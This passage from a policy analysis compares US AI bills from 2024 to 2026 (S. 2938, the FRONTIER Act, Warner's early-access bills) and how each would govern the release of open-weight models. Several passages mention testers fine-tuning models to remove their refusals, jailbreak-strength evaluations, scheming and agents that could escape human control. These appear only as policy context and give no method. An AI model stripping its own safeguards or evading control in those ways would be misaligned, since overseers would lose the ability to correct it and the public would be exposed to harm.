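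The act's broad list of dangers does little harm while the test results have no legal effect. It may even help, because researchers learn more by looking for many dangers than for four, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had criticized the 2024 framework for leaving out loss of control. But if Congress later made the list the standard for a license without narrowing it, an official could find grounds to refuse almost any release.

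The bill's tests would suit open weights better than those in S. 5616, under which a developer would run the government's test on its own model and send in the results. Energy's program would have to use methods at least as strong as expected real-world jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Its testers would need expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers'. Since the Secretary could demand the weights, the testers could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, as a hostile user would after an open release. The bill doesn't specifically require this, although MIRI had recommended it for open models in its comments on the 2024 framework.

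### Training, internal use and later incidents

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a personal view by a member of its governance team, welcomes the bill as a first step. It praises the bill's attention to loss of control and scheming, and the precedent of placing even small burdens on AI development when necessary. It criticizes the bill for not addressing how the United States could be sure that other countries aren't building dangerous systems, and for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a model or starts using it internally.

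MIRI's criticism about training is mostly right in practice, although the Secretary could ask for data on a model still in training. A person becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duties to participate and answer requests don't depend on any plan to deploy. But no company would have to announce that it had begun training, so the Secretary would often not know whom to ask. This gap is serious for open weights because a model that is stolen or leaked during training becomes an open model without ever reaching the testers.

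S. 2938 also leaves a gap after release, because it defines an adverse AI incident in detail but requires nobody to report one. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, says testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", and wants developers to report harmful events as well. For open weights, a reporting duty on developers alone would achieve little, because they can't see what users do with downloaded copies. Reports would also have to come from companies that run open models for customers and from the victims of attacks.

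### Licensing and nationalization

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. If the program opened on time, the first plan would draw on about nine months of testing. The Secretary would then update it at least once a year until the program ended.

The plan would have to recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures", based on the test data. So although S. 2938 would not itself create a licensing requirement, it would require the Energy Department to propose one. A Secretary who opposed licensing could recommend minimal requirements, and Congress could ignore the plan. Still, the bill seems best understood as the first of two steps toward what Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023. Congress would first gather evidence and then decide whether any models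 need approval before release.

This sequence has an advantage for open weights, because a year of tests could replace forecasts with evidence of how much models help with weapons and how quickly testers can remove the models' safeguards. But any dangerous weights published in the meantime would stay public.

The plan would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services automatically and continuously. Such monitoring might reveal a training run that a developer hadn't disclosed. The plan would have to suggest whether the permanent system needs a new office, a new agency or more money. The bill doesn't require a recommendation on open weights, although a licensing system would be hard to design without addressing them.

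The program would also develop options for "preventing or managing" the development of artificial superintelligence, if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to do these things. One of the options is "potential nationalization", in which the government would take over a company or its technology.

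Biometric Update called the clause on government takeover perhaps the most controversial in the bill. A MIRI writer welcomed it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. The clause authorizes only a proposal, so the Secretary could not seize anything without another law. It is also poorly suited to open weights, because taking over the laboratory that trained a model would give the government no control over copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

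### Energy or Commerce

The strongest argument for having the Energy Department evaluate AI risks is still its experience with weapons secrets, which few civilian agencies share. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to *Department of Energy AI Act*, a document from Senator Joe Manchin's office about the bill he and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced in 2024. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration runs classified computing that helps maintain the nuclear stockpile. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal agencies, lists AI risk evaluation among the bill's requirements, so the idea of giving the department this job was already before the Senate.

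The Department of Energy also has computers that would help with testing, since running and fine-tuning a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Genesis Mission, which combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities in one system. But the mission is meant to speed up American AI, so the department would be promoting the technology while judging its dangers. The Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, has a similar conflict.

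The Energy Department is less suited to the rest of the list. It has no special knowledge of civil liberties or labor markets, and the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have more expertise in cyberattacks. S. 5616 would have brought specialists from both agencies into the Commerce Department's office, but S. 2938 doesn't require the Energy Department to consult any other agency.

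The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that this work should stay at Commerce. Its paper *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes a later draft that reuses the scheme in S. 2938. The foundation argued that CAISI already has relationships with frontier developers and the national laboratories, and that an unfunded second program at the Energy Department would duplicate CAISI's work.

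The foundation also objects to the duty to hand over weights, training data and code. A company's weights may represent billions of dollars of research, and a second copy on government computers gives foreign spies another target. The foundation pointed to the Energy Department's record: 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, the Russian SolarWinds breach of 2020, and a breach in July 2025 at a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

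The risk that someone could steal the government's copy of the weights is a strong objection for closed models. A developer that plans to publish its weights loses much less if they are stolen a month early, although it may still want to keep its training data and code secret. But if the Energy Department's report persuaded the developer to keep a dangerous model private, a stolen government copy could still end up online, which would defeat the purpose of the test. The bill sets no security standards for the department's own copies.

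Chemical Facility Security News also warned that nothing in the bill would stop the Department of Energy from sharing the information it receives, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Existing law gives some protection, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and classified information from disclosure, and it is a crime for a federal employee to reveal a trade secret without legal authority. Congress could still reassure developers by adding a confidentiality rule to the bill, particularly on sharing with other agencies.

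It might be best to have CAISI deal with the companies while the national laboratories run the classified tests. It is much less clear that the Department of Energy should decide whether a company may publish weights, but S. 2938 doesn't give it that decision.

### Is it regulation?

The think tank also objected to compulsory cooperation, comparing mandatory testing to a Food and Drug Administration for AI models. It argued that the creation of CAISI had settled that debate in favor of voluntary standards, and called the voluntary system "a healthy equilibrium". The comparison with drugs goes too far, because the FDA can keep a product off the market after bad results and the Department of Energy could not. But a company that refused to hand over its weights could not lawfully release its model, which is substantial regulation even without a required test score.

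Voluntary testing works only while companies agree to it, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. This is especially important for open weights because there may be only one chance to test a model before it spreads. A compromise would require all frontier developers to allow the tests but let them keep the weights on their own secure computers, where government staff could work. S. 2938 wouldn't forbid this, since the Secretary could choose what to request.

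Chemical Facility Security News, which had argued that the bill amounts to regulation in practice, wrote in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) that opposition from the AI industry might stop it, but didn't name a company or quote a specific complaint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a lighter requirement, that developers publish their test methods and plans for reducing risks before release, though Biometric Update pointed out that he wasn't endorsing this bill. Under his proposal, a developer would keep its weights and run its own tests, so the public would have to trust the company to report bad results.

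### The text returns in 2026

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the bill's second cosponsor, after Blumenthal. She sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, to which the bill was referred the day Hawley introduced it. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the referral. No House member appears to have introduced a companion bill.

Blackburn also included the scheme in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she published as a discussion draft on 18 March. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the same evaluation program at the Department of Energy, the same duty to participate and the same ban on deployment until the developer complies. The headings of the two main sections match those in S. 2938. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026)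 confirms that the threshold is still 10^26 operations.

The surrounding provisions could affect open weights. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says the draft would also authorize CAISI, giving both Commerce and Energy a role in evaluating AI. The draft would generally take effect 180 days after enactment, so unless the testing provisions have their own date, Energy would have time to open the program before the bar on deployment applied.

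Before deploying a product in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to sue a Chinese company that posts weights online, but not to collect damages. The draft would also let people sue developers for harm caused by defective AI systems. Someone who substantially modifies or misuses a system could be liable too, but the original developer might still have to defend itself in court. That risk could affect a company's decision to publish weights more than a test it doesn't have to pass.

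In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites and other systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote in their letter, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

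Some of the bill's early supporters later wanted more than testing. When the senators introduced it, Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, and the group's president praised it for creating "rules of the road" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). A year later, the group joined others in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The bill, S. 2938, would only have the Department of Energy recommend such standards to Congress.

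Blumenthal urged support for the bill again at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley used the hearing to promote another bill he was preparing, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. If Congress passed both, an Energy Department report warning that an agent could escape human control might become evidence of recklessness against a developer that published the weights anyway. But much of the testing would be classified, so a hospital the agent had attacked might struggle to use the report in court.

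## The FRONTIER Act and the Senate proposals of 2026: audits, early access and emergency orders

Under the House's FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish the weights of any model without asking permission, unless the Secretary of Commerce had already issued an emergency order against the release. In the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted government testers to get each model some weeks before its release. Three senators negotiating a bipartisan bill reportedly wanted a power to block unsafe models.

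### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its focus as model safety and AI's effects on workers. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

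On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day. The new bill is stricter than the draft in some places. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

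The sponsors also changed their definition of a model. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who published the weights would plainly have published the model. The bill instead borrows a more general definition of AI from a 2020 law and relies on its own definition of "deploy" to cover open release.

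### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It would not cover a model built only to design viruses, however much computing was used to train it, whereas S. 5616 would have covered such a model if it was above the threshold.

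The bill then sorts developers by money. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
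| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A startup that had spent $9 billion and had $40 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Open-weight developers are more likely than others to be in this position, because a company that gives away its best model has less to sell.

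Meta and OpenAI, which have both published open weights, would almost certainly count as very large. A smaller lab could publish an equally capable model and face much lighter duties. The sponsors presumably wanted to spare small companies the cost of an audit. That is reasonable for most rules, but the danger of a published model doesn't depend on its publisher's income.

The tests count the money of a developer's affiliates, which should stop a rich company from avoiding them by putting its AI work in a poor subsidiary. But the definition of "affiliate" covers only companies that control each other "through an intermediary" and leaves out direct ownership, which similar laws normally include. A court might read direct ownership into the definition, but Congress could easily add it.

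Foreign developers are subject to the same criteria if they operate in interstate or foreign commerce, and offering a model for download to Americans probably qualifies. Many would still have few obligations under the bill. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3, the base for its R1 model of January 2025, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The bill would cover the developer of a newer Chinese model above the threshold. But unlike Senator Blackburn's draft, it doesn't require foreign companies to name an American agent to receive legal papers, so collecting a fine would be hard.

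The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Oddly, the bill requires that official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. Over time, a growing number of dangerous models would fall outside the bill, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

Fine-tuning is less of a problem than it was under S. 5616. A hospital that adapts an open frontier model has a model above the threshold if the original training counts, but the hospital itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that it isn't a frontier developer. Even if a court disagreed, the hospital would mostly owe a public report when it shared its version, and it wouldn't have to run a government test.

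### How the bill treats weights

The bill never uses the terms "open source" or "open weights". Posting weights would still almost certainly count as deployment, because under the bill a developer deploys a model by making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it. This exception lets outside testers work before launch, but it might also cover a restricted release to researchers, like Meta's first release of LLaMA. The developer would then not have to file a report before sending out the files, and officials might first learn of the release from an incident report after the weights had leaked.

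Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deployed a new model, covering the model's intended use, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessment carried out under the developer's framework. A developer could therefore post the report and the weights together, so nobody in government would have a chance to read the report before people downloaded the weights.

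The bill comes closest to a special rule for open release in its treatment of models that the public can already use. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. A company that had hosted a model for a year and then decided to publish its weights would therefore need a new report, and couldn't rely on an assessment done on the basis that its own filters would be running. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria.

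The FRONTIER Act also avoids the conflict in S. 5616 between securing weights and publishing them, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of only "nonpublic" weights.

The incident rules fit open models less well. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident", and many open-weight licenses forbid some changes or uses. Suppose a developer's license bans removing the safeguards, and the developer learns that someone has removed them and posted the result. Read literally, the rules would give the developer 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. The developer of a popular model could have to file such reports every day. The sponsors were probably thinking of hackers inside a company's network, but the reports might be useful, since the government would otherwise have no regular way of learning about versions without safeguards.

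### A framework the developer can rewrite

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework would have to state the company's risk thresholds, how the company tests models against them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy.

If a company wrote that it would never publish the weights of a model that gives real help with a pathogen, the law would require it to keep that promise. Breaking it could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. But the company could drop the promise and publish the weights soon afterward, because it would have 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish a justification.

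Government minimum standards might prevent this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and could probably require developers to assess an open release separately, with the model's refusals removed. A rule barring frameworks from permitting open release above some level of capability would be harder to defend, because the bill leaves companies to choose their own thresholds and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

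Large developers would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. They would have to disclose their owners and pay a fee, and the Under Secretary would have no power to refuse a registration. A company that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day.

### What an IVO would judge

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need an IVO to judge whether its framework and other safeguards are good enough. IVOs would be private organizations licensed by the Under Secretary, so the FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models.

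To get a license, an applicant would propose its own tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it would have continuing access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk, including one caused by a substantial modification such as publishing weights, but an assessment ordered after publication would come too late to prevent the release or its effects.

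An IVO would assess whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, an auditor could accept some danger from a model expected to bring major medical advances. S. 5616 and the 2024 framework did not consider benefits.

The result would depend heavily on guesses, because nobody has data that would settle the probabilities. If an auditor thinks a published model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. If a colleague puts the chance at one in 100, the expected toll is 10,000.

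The standard also makes the wrong comparison for open weights. A very useful model might pass because its total benefits exceed its risks, even if hosting it without releasing the weights would deliver nearly all of those benefits with far less risk. An auditor should compare the extra benefit of publishing the weights with the extra danger, which the bill neither forbids nor requires.

An auditor that found a serious weakness would recommend a correction. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the auditor would then have a week to say whether that was adequate. These steps would not clearly require the company to follow the recommendation or to delay a release in the meantime. One clause would let the Under Secretary write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the provisions on licensing auditors and may apply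 only to auditors.

An auditor could trigger a ban only by referring a model to the Secretary of Commerce, which it would have to do within 72 hours of deciding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

These audits might not produce a first assessment until well over 18 months after enactment. The rules for licensing auditors could take 180 days, and very large developers would have a year to retain an auditor after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on a client.

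### Stopping a release by emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would take effect at once and would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue.

The order could be limited to particular people, uses or "channels of access", or depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company to publish a model's weights but let it keep hosting the model behind filters, much as the 2024 framework's tiers would have allowed.

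The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A company would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a judge might well agree. The Secretary would have a stronger case against an open release planned for next week than against a hosted model, because the chance to prevent the harm would soon be gone.

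The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as giving help that "is not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon.

If a Chinese model with the same abilities is already online, that last phrase could let a developer argue that the help is publicly available and its own model adds no risk. But a separate clause excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which implies that another model's answers shouldn't count. The sponsors seem to have wanted to stop developers from justifying each release by the one before, but they should have put the same limit in both places.

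The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. But the order would bind the developer only once an official had served it, so a developer planning an open release could defeat the order by publishing the weights before then. The Secretary could skip the notice if the risk were too imminent, and would usually have to if the weights were still unpublished.

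The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 more days. The Secretary would have the burden of showing adequate evidence at the hearing. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order could follow, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. A court could review the final order, but could review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

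Short orders suit hosted models, because officials can issue a new order if one lapses by mistake or the facts change. For weights, a developer could publish them during a single gap between orders, and a later order couldn't undo the release. To keep a model private for five years, the government would have to make about 20 successive findings, all on time and able to survive a lawsuit. The expiry dates do make the bill easier to defend under the First Amendment than an indefinite ban on publication, because officials must keep justifying the restriction.

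Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years. These penalties would probably deter an American company, but they wouldn't apply to a developer that publishes before any order exists.

So the Secretary's knowledge matters more than the Secretary's power. A very large developer's IVO might hear of a planned release and refer it. A large developer would send quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A frontier developer below both tiers would have no auditor and owe no summaries. Unless an incident occurred, its first required notice to the government could be the public report it posts with the weights. The Secretary could learn more from voluntary testing at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, but a developer in a hurry could decline.

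The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer cite that risk to force a withdrawal like Anthropic's through export controls without following the new procedure. Officials could still act for other reasons, and a lawsuit over a future restriction might depend mostly on their real reason.

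### An order after the weights are public

On paper, an emergency order issued after publication would cover every version of the model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging its weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading the order by renaming a suspended model or distilling it into a new one.

The list of people bound is much shorter. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A website that stores the official download for the developer would probably have to remove it. A student who had already downloaded the model and reposted it for her own reasons wouldn't be acting in concert with the developer. The Secretary couldn't issue a separate order against her either, because orders can address only frontier developers.

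An order could still do some good by taking down the best-known copy, ending the developer's updates and technical support, and keeping the company from publishing a stronger successor, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

### Warner's early-access bills

Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote two bills that would let the government look at models before release. He introduced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in July. It has no compute threshold. It covers a model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety, or that "could be modified" to do so. For open weights this is a better definition than a threshold of 10^26 operations, because it covers small dangerous models and doesn't exempt a model for having safeguards that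 users can remove. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work out which capabilities count. Until it did, a developer might struggle to know whether its model was covered.

A provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this duty with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework. The bill doesn't mention open source. Courts read "commerce" broadly, so a free download that crosses state lines would probably qualify. Congress could remove the doubt by using the definition of "deploy" from earlier Senate bills.

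The NSA couldn't stop a release. It would share security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, and the provider could publish after 21 days. This makes the requirement a participation condition, like the one in S. 2938, with the advantage that officials can't extend the period.

The bill would also give early access to operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, who could test a model against their own systems in a secure setting before its release. If a model can find software flaws that attackers could exploit, three weeks' warning might let defenders repair the worst of them. That would be valuable even if nobody had the power to prevent an open release. The warning would help much less against biological weapons, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 21 days.

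The penalties are poorly suited to open weights. A provider that denied the NSA access would owe at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" was available. A developer could argue that it no longer controls weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to cure the violation, which would require withdrawing the model from commerce. If withdrawal means removing every copy, an open developer could never cure its violation. If it means deleting the original download, the developer could publish without notice, take the file down a few days later and give it to the NSA without paying a penalty.

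Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, went further. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, provide for access to models 45 days before release, and set enforceable standards. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

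The enforceable standards could let the board stop a release, which 45 days of access would not do by itself. If a standard required developers only to test for certain dangers, a company could publish its model once it had run the tests. If a standard limited how much help a model may give with a weapon once its refusals are removed, publishing a model over the limit would break the law, and the board would in effect have a test that models had to pass. The 45 days would give the board time to find the problem and warn the developer, or to seek a court order. The same question about free downloads arises as in the July bill, and a standard written for hosted services might not cover open models at all.

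### A power to block, and standards for open models

The bipartisan Senate draft came from Majority Leader Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Companies could reportedly challenge a block in federal court. These terms were under negotiation, and by 29 September it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

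A power to block resembles the veto in S. 5616. As with that veto, its effect on open weights would depend on whether developers had to give notice and wait.

A duty of care, by contrast, generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, and a court decides afterward whether it did. Developers know that users can strip a published model's refusals for little money, so a company could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. Whether publishing was still reasonable might depend on how dangerous the stripped model was and what similar models were already available. For a company with a lot to lose, that uncertainty could be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

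Access to federal court would answer part of the constitutional objection to S. 5616, but if the developer has to sue, the problem under *Freedman* remains.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would require safety standards to address open-source models, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the FRONTIER Act do not address. The requirement would leave open how the standards should do this. A standard could ban the publication of the most dangerous open models, require testing with the models' refusals removed, or exempt open developers from duties they can't perform, such as monitoring users, and it could sensibly do all three.

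### Private auditors or government testers

The 2026 bills differ on who should evaluate a model. The FRONTIER Act relies on private IVOs, while Warner's July bill relies on a federal agency, the NSA, as S. 2938 would have relied on the Energy Department.

Supporters of IVOs can argue that these organizations could pay salaries close to those of AI companies, and that the system wouldn't depend on Congress for funding because very large developers would bear the cost. An IVO would also monitor a company all year. A government tester that gets a model 21 days before release sees only the finished product, although decisions about training data and security may matter as much. An IVO could also work on the company's premises, which would avoid putting a copy of the weights on government computers.

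Private auditing also reduces the influence of politics on whether a model is published. An official who dislikes a company might find reasons to distrust its model. But a developer could choose among several IVOs, so one unreasonable auditor couldn't stop it from publishing.

Letting developers choose their auditor is also the main weakness. A developer may pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to many risky ones. Since each IVO would propose its own tests, the Under Secretary would have to make sure not to license any IVO whose tests were too easy.

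The FRONTIER Act has several defenses against this. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules and could see the unredacted reports. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent, a provision that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as a lesson from finance. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the failure, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored.

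The threat of losing its license gives an auditor that expects to judge many models a good reason to be careful, but revoking the license after a failure does nothing about weights that are already public. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for willful misconduct, which an auditor that had followed the rules could never be guilty of. A careless auditor would therefore risk little beyond its license, though without some protection perhaps no firm would take the job, because a single mistake could bankrupt it.

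Government testers have an advantage when a test requires knowledge of weapons secrets. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, but few private firms have people with the right clearances. The NSA has comparable expertise in cyberattacks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might be tempted to use the flaws a new model finds before telling anyone to fix them.

In their letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go beyond the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would make audits mandatory, but it would leave much of the standard to companies and IVOs, and it would bar states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure or incident reports.

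Private auditors seem the better choice for most of what an AI company does, because they can monitor it continuously and their mistakes can be corrected. Publishing weights is different because whoever assesses the model has only one chance to get it right. It would make sense for government specialists to run the CBRN and cyber tests on a model intended for open release, and for the IVO to check everything else. Whoever does the testing, the developer would have to wait for the results before publishing the weights, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require.

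## Three hypothetical releases under each proposal

Suppose three companies each train a general-purpose model and post its weights on a public website. Each model refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens, but once someone removes the refusals, it gives a non-expert real help with growing one. One American company trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 operations, well under the 10^26 threshold. Another American company trains a large model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A Chinese company uses the same number of operations to train its model, which Americans can download.

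| Text | Small American model | Large American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Probably covers it. The oversight body might stop publication through license conditions. Weak support in the wording | Same answer | Doesn't mention foreign companies. Doubtful |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | Exempts it. Firm | Covers it. The licensing body could refuse an open release. Firm | Doesn't mention foreign developers. Doubtful |
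| S. 5616 | Exempts it. Firm | Covers it. A Commerce under secretary could prohibit publication. Firm on the power, weak on any duty to wait | Probably covers it. The same official could prohibit publication but would struggle to enforce the order |
| S. 2938 | Exempts it. Firm | Covers it. Nobody could stop publication once the company had taken part in testing. Fairly firm | Probably covers it. Publication would be unlawful until the company took part, but hard to punish |
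| FRONTIER Act | Exempts it. Firm, with one exception for derived models | Covers it. The Secretary of Commerce could stop publication by serving an emergency order first. Firm | Covers it if the company operates in American commerce. The Secretary would have to serve the order on the company |
| Warner's July bill | Covers it once a board lists the capability. Nobody could stop publication after 21 days. Fairly firm | Same answer | Probably the same duty, but hard to enforce |
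| S. 321 (Hawley's decoupling bill) | Might ban publication as an export to China. Doubtful | Same answer | Would ban Americans from importing it. Fairly firm |

Senator Blackburn's draft would affect the three releases in much the same way as S. 2938, whose testing scheme it copies. The table leaves out Warner's later bill and the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, because their effect would depend on standards or wording that nobody had settled.

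### Counting a model's operations

A model's training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are essentially the weights, and tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

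For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the figure Meta reported. The multiplier is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions from training AI, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. Even at 8, Llama 3.1 would have used about half the threshold amount. For a model that the formula puts at 9 × 10^25, the choice of multiplier could decide whether the law applies, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

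Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only those active parameters when estimating training compute. It puts Trinity Large, an American open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, at 1.3 × 10^24 operations. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot trained a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

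The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and this can take a lot of additional computing. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts that computing. The two Senate bills don't mention reinforcement learning, but both refer to the computing used to train a model, which most naturally includes every stage of training.

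### Which open models have passed 10^26?

It's hard to name an open-weight model that has certainly passed 10^26 training operations. Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2, has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. At that size, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in the main training run, ten times as many as it used for K2. K3 probably fell short, unless its reinforcement learning used an enormous amount of compute.

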